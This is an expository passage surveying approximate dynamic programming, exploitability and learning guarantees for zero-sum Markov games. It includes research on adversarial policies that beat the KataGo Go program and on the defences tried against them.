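| Q-learning, another Q-learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The last policy looks best until it faces an opponent trained to beat it. Because it doesn't randomise, a perfect defence exists, and the challenger found one. The game is symmetric, so an optimal policy would at least break even against any opponent. Littman describes the better minimax-Q policy as only barely beatable, but this understates its weakness, since it lost 62.5% of its games. Learning had not converged after a million steps, even though the game has only 760 states.

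### Linear features for games

On a grid of 40 by 40 squares, the soccer table would need 127,920,000 values. In 2002, Lagoudakis and Parr replaced the table with a weighted sum of features, Q(s,a,b) ≈ φ(s,a,b)·w, in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*. They used 36 features, such as the attacker's distance from the goal, with separate weights for each of the 25 pairs of actions, for a total of 900 weights.

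Their method is a form of least-squares policy iteration that reuses one fixed set of recorded transitions:

1. In each recorded next state, solve the matrix game for the current weights. This gives the planner's probabilities and the adversary's best reply.
2. Holding both fixed, solve a system of linear equations for new weights.
3. Repeat until the weights settle.

Since step 2 fixes both players' choices, the method resembles the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak algorithm, which can cycle even with exact tables. Lagoudakis and Parr stopped after at most 25 rounds on the small grid.

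On a four-by-four grid, Lagoudakis and Parr could compute the optimal player and compare the learned player with it. The learned player improved with more data, up to 40,000 transitions from random games, but approximation errors may have kept it from reaching the optimal player's level. On an eight-by-eight grid with 1,400 features, training usually converged in about eight rounds. The resulting policies also played reasonably on a 40-by-40 grid without retraining, and almost matched a benchmark player. That player used the same features, so the comparison can't show what the features leave out. Lagoudakis and Parr acknowledge that large games have no gold standard, because nobody knows the optimal opponent.

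The method has no general convergence guarantee, but they proved one for a special case in which the players decide only whether to leave the game, such as two business partners who can each force a buy-out. Until someone leaves, the players' actions don't affect how the state changes. If the value of continuing in a state changes by some amount, the value of that state's matrix game changes by at most that amount, so solving the games never widens the root-mean-square gap between two value functions. The projection onto the features doesn't widen it either, and discounting shrinks it. This argument fails when the players' actions also affect the state.

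### How errors grow with the horizon

In a robust MDP, an error of up to ε in every update can cost the final policy up to 2γε/(1−γ)². In a game, the matrix games may also have only approximate solutions. Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, include this second error, ε′, and bound the total loss by

2γε/(1−γ)² + ε′/(1−γ)².

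The analysis covers approximate value iteration, policy iteration and a method between the two. It measures errors with Lp norms, which average the errors over states, as fitting methods do.

For γ = 0.9 the bound is 180ε + 100ε′, and for γ = 0.99 it is 19,800ε + 10,000ε′. A horizon ten times as long makes the bound about a hundred times as large, while the largest possible value grows only tenfold. The soccer players did far better than these worst cases. But a planner can't compute ε for a large game, and so can't use the bound to certify any particular policy.

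### Exploitability

Littman's challengers measure a policy's exploitability, which head-to-head results miss. Exploitability is the gap between the value of the game and what the policy earns against its best-responding opponent, so it is zero for an optimal policy. In the one-step game with 3 and 1 on the diagonal, whose value is 3/4, a planner who picks each row half the time earns 1.5 against column 1 and 0.5 against column 2. The opponent's best response is column 2, so the exploitability is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4.

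With the planner's policy fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary MDP, so the best response is easy to compute when the states fit in a table. In a large game, the computation still has to cover every position. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call this barely feasible for a two-player form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰.

Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent with a neural network and a search that could consult the policy under test. In two small games, where the exact answer is known, neural opponents found between 86% and 97% of the available gain. In large games, a trained opponent gives only a lower bound on that gain, because a better opponent may exist. When they attacked successive versions of a chess program, they found an exploit for an early version but none for later ones. They suspect that their opponent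 never won against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

Exploitability is also a crude measure in games such as chess and Go, which have no hidden information. If a player always makes the same move in the same position, exploitability shows only whether a best response can beat it. A strong program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that resigns every game. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much training it takes to find the exploit.

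### Go as a test

Go should suit approximate methods well. Its rules are known exactly, so the transitions are certain, and the players take turns, so there are no matrix games to solve. The strongest public program, KataGo, uses a neural network to assign a probability to each move and estimate the chance of winning. A tree search uses the network to examine possible continuations, and the network learns to reproduce the search's choices. The program produces more training data by playing against itself. Idealised forms of self-play converge to an optimal policy.

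In ordinary play, KataGo plays Go far better than people do. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Before the match, Shin had said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, which doesn't require seeing the weights. Training began against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

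The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this strategy and trained again.

The second adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The amount of search is the number of "visits", or simulated lines of play, per move:

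| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. KataGo is already much stronger than any person at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits can take over an hour per move. Search therefore reduces the weakness but does not remove it.

Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It loses to human amateurs, so it isn't a better player overall. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher even beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

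KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the trick was under way. The original adversary then stopped working, but after Wang and colleagues retrained it, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. For the second, they used a transformer instead of a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. The 27% figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

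| Defence | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
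| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other attacks are variations on the ring, which a person who knows the trick can easily defend against.

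The defences made attacks harder, and each one held against the adversaries used in training, but they did not generalise to the next adversary. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. The transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that meets only its own style of play may never see the positions it misjudges.

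Both teams suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using the regularised methods that have worked in the board game Stratego, but they didn't test either on Go. The problem may also have outlasted these experiments, though the evidence for this is a player's remark without test results. In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that deliberately clumsy play can still beat the best programs, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

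### Guarantees for learning large games

Theorists have meanwhile asked what a learner needs to find a nearly unexploitable policy. In *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020), Xie and colleagues assumed that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and the two actions. This is stronger than assuming that the final values are linear, and it ensures that every update can be written as a linear function of the features.

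Their learner explores through optimism, overestimating whatever it hasn't tried. In a game, the planner's optimistic estimate is too high and the adversary's is too low, so the two estimates no longer describe a zero-sum game. No efficient method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium (a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating) in general matrix games. Xie and colleagues instead compute a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution over pairs of actions such that neither player would gain by ignoring it and always playing one fixed action. A linear program finds this equilibrium, so the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time.

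Over T steps in episodes of H periods, the total exploitability is at most of order √(d³H³T), where d is the number of features. The number of states doesn't appear in this bound, but d can be large. With the 900 soccer features, d³ is 729 million, and in the special case of a table, d equals the number of states times the number of pairs of actions.

*Towards General Function Approximation In Zero-sum Markov Games* (Huang et al., 2021) goes beyond linear features. It covers a learner who controls one player against an arbitrary opponent and a learner who controls both players. In the first case, the amount of data needed depends on the "minimax Eluder dimension", which measures how many times a learner that has fitted all earlier data can still predict new data badly.

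*The Power of Exploiter* (Jin, Liu and Yu, 2021) uses a related dimension and adds a second learner, the exploiter, which looks for a best response to the main player's current policy. The main player then learns from the games in which it does badly. Self-play in Go has no exploiter. Tseng and colleagues imitated one with neural networks in their nine-round experiment.

The theorem requires the function class to contain the game's Bellman update of each of its members, and the relevant dimension to be small. The algorithms of Huang and colleagues and of Jin, Liu and Yu also search through every function that fits the data. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this for general classes, so the results show how much data is enough but don't provide programs that could be run on Go.

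### When the transitions are uncertain too

A robust Markov game adds nature's choice of transition probabilities to the opponent's choice of action. With a separate uncertainty set for each state and pair of actions, the equations are

Q(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ min over p in U(s,a,b) of Σ p(s′) v(s′)

v(s) = val [ Q(s,a,b) ].

Neither the minimum nor val can widen the largest gap between two value functions, so the update is again a contraction with factor γ.

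This assumes that nature acts in the opponent's favor. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, point out that the game stops being zero-sum if each player guards against a different worst case. Suppose a rival pays the planner whatever the machine earns, and the machine runs constantly with a breakdown probability between 0 and 0.2. The planner assumes a probability of 0.2 and plans to receive 54.2, while the rival assumes 0 and plans to pay 100.

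A learner needs more data as the number of joint actions grows. Without further assumptions, it can't use what happens after the pair (a,b) to predict what happens after (a,b′), so it has to sample every combination. Two soccer players have 25 combinations. Twenty players with two actions each have 1,048,576, and researchers call this growth the curse of multiagency. *Learning in Zero-Sum Team Markov Games Using Factored Value Functions* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) presents an early remedy. It writes a team's value as a sum of parts, so the amount of computation depends on how the parts overlap.

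In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, posted in May, Gai and Shi (2026) avoid the product for robust games with linear features. They take the other players' policies as given and average the nominal transitions over those players' actions. They model the uncertainty as a total variation set around this average. Each player needs features only of the state and that player's own action, and the averaged transitions and rewards must be linear in those features.

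The table gives the number of simulator samples needed for an error of ε when the uncertainty sets are small, ignoring constants. It includes two tabular methods from 2024 that Gai and Shi use for comparison. S is the number of states, and the last two columns give only the factor that depends on the players' actions.

| Method | Order of samples | Two players, five actions each | Twenty players, two actions each |
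|---|---|---|---|
| Table, a set for each joint action | S H⁴ × (product of action counts) / ε² | 25 | 1,048,576 |
| Table, averaged sets | S H⁷ × (sum of action counts) / ε⁴ | 10 | 40 |
| Gai and Shi, with d features | H⁹ d³ / ε⁴ | 125 | 8 |

In the table's last row, d is set to the number of states times the largest number of actions any player has. With good features, d can be much smaller, and the number of states can be infinite.

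The averages change whenever another player's policy changes, so the learner needs fresh samples as the policies improve, and the bounds contain higher powers of H and 1/ε. With two players, episodes of ten periods, a largest possible total reward of 10 and a permitted error of 1, the tabular method with averaged sets needs 400 times as many samples as the one with a set for each joint action. If each player has two actions, it needs fewer samples only when there are about 15 or more players. For Gai and Shi's method, the bound is about 10¹² samples even with ten features. These results matter more for games with many players than for Shapley's game.

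Gai and Shi also have a different goal. Each player in their game has its own rewards and uncertainty set, and their algorithm finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. In an ordinary zero-sum matrix game, each player's part of such an equilibrium is an optimal policy, but that doesn't carry over when the players guard against different worst cases.

Gai and Shi's second algorithm is for players who learn during play. Zheng and Lin's earlier linear method, from 2025, uses features of joint actions and assumes that the lowest possible value is zero, as the fail-state assumption does in robust MDPs. Gai and Shi's algorithm needs neither, but its players must be able to collect trajectories from unfavourable models in the uncertainty set as well as the nominal one. A simulator can provide these trajectories, but a log of past decisions can't.

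Zhou and Wei's paper, from October 2026, returns to two-player games with a shared zero-sum reward and allows general function classes. Their algorithm learns only from nominal transitions. Like Ghosh and colleagues' method for robust MDPs, it replaces nature's minimisation with a fitted dual function and discards value functions that are inconsistent with the data. It then solves a matrix game in each state, and sometimes has one player deviate from the planned policy to collect data on possible exploits.

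For general function classes, the guarantee depends on the data covering the states that worst-case play would reach. Zhou and Wei prove complete results for tables and for some linear and kernel methods, but their experiments are small. The complexity of their tabular version grows with H × S × |A| × |B|, which includes the product of the two players' action counts. With suitable linear features, it depends on the number of features instead.

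The quantity Zhou and Wei bound is also weaker than exploitability. It compares the value of the game with what the planner earns when the two learned policies play each other. In the one-step game with 3 and 1 on the diagonal, suppose the planner always plays row 1 and the adversary plays column 1 a quarter of the time. The planner earns 3/4 on average, which is the value of the game, so the measured regret is zero. But if the adversary switches to always playing column 2, the planner earns nothing. They note that a guarantee against every opponent would need separate control of what each player could gain by deviating.
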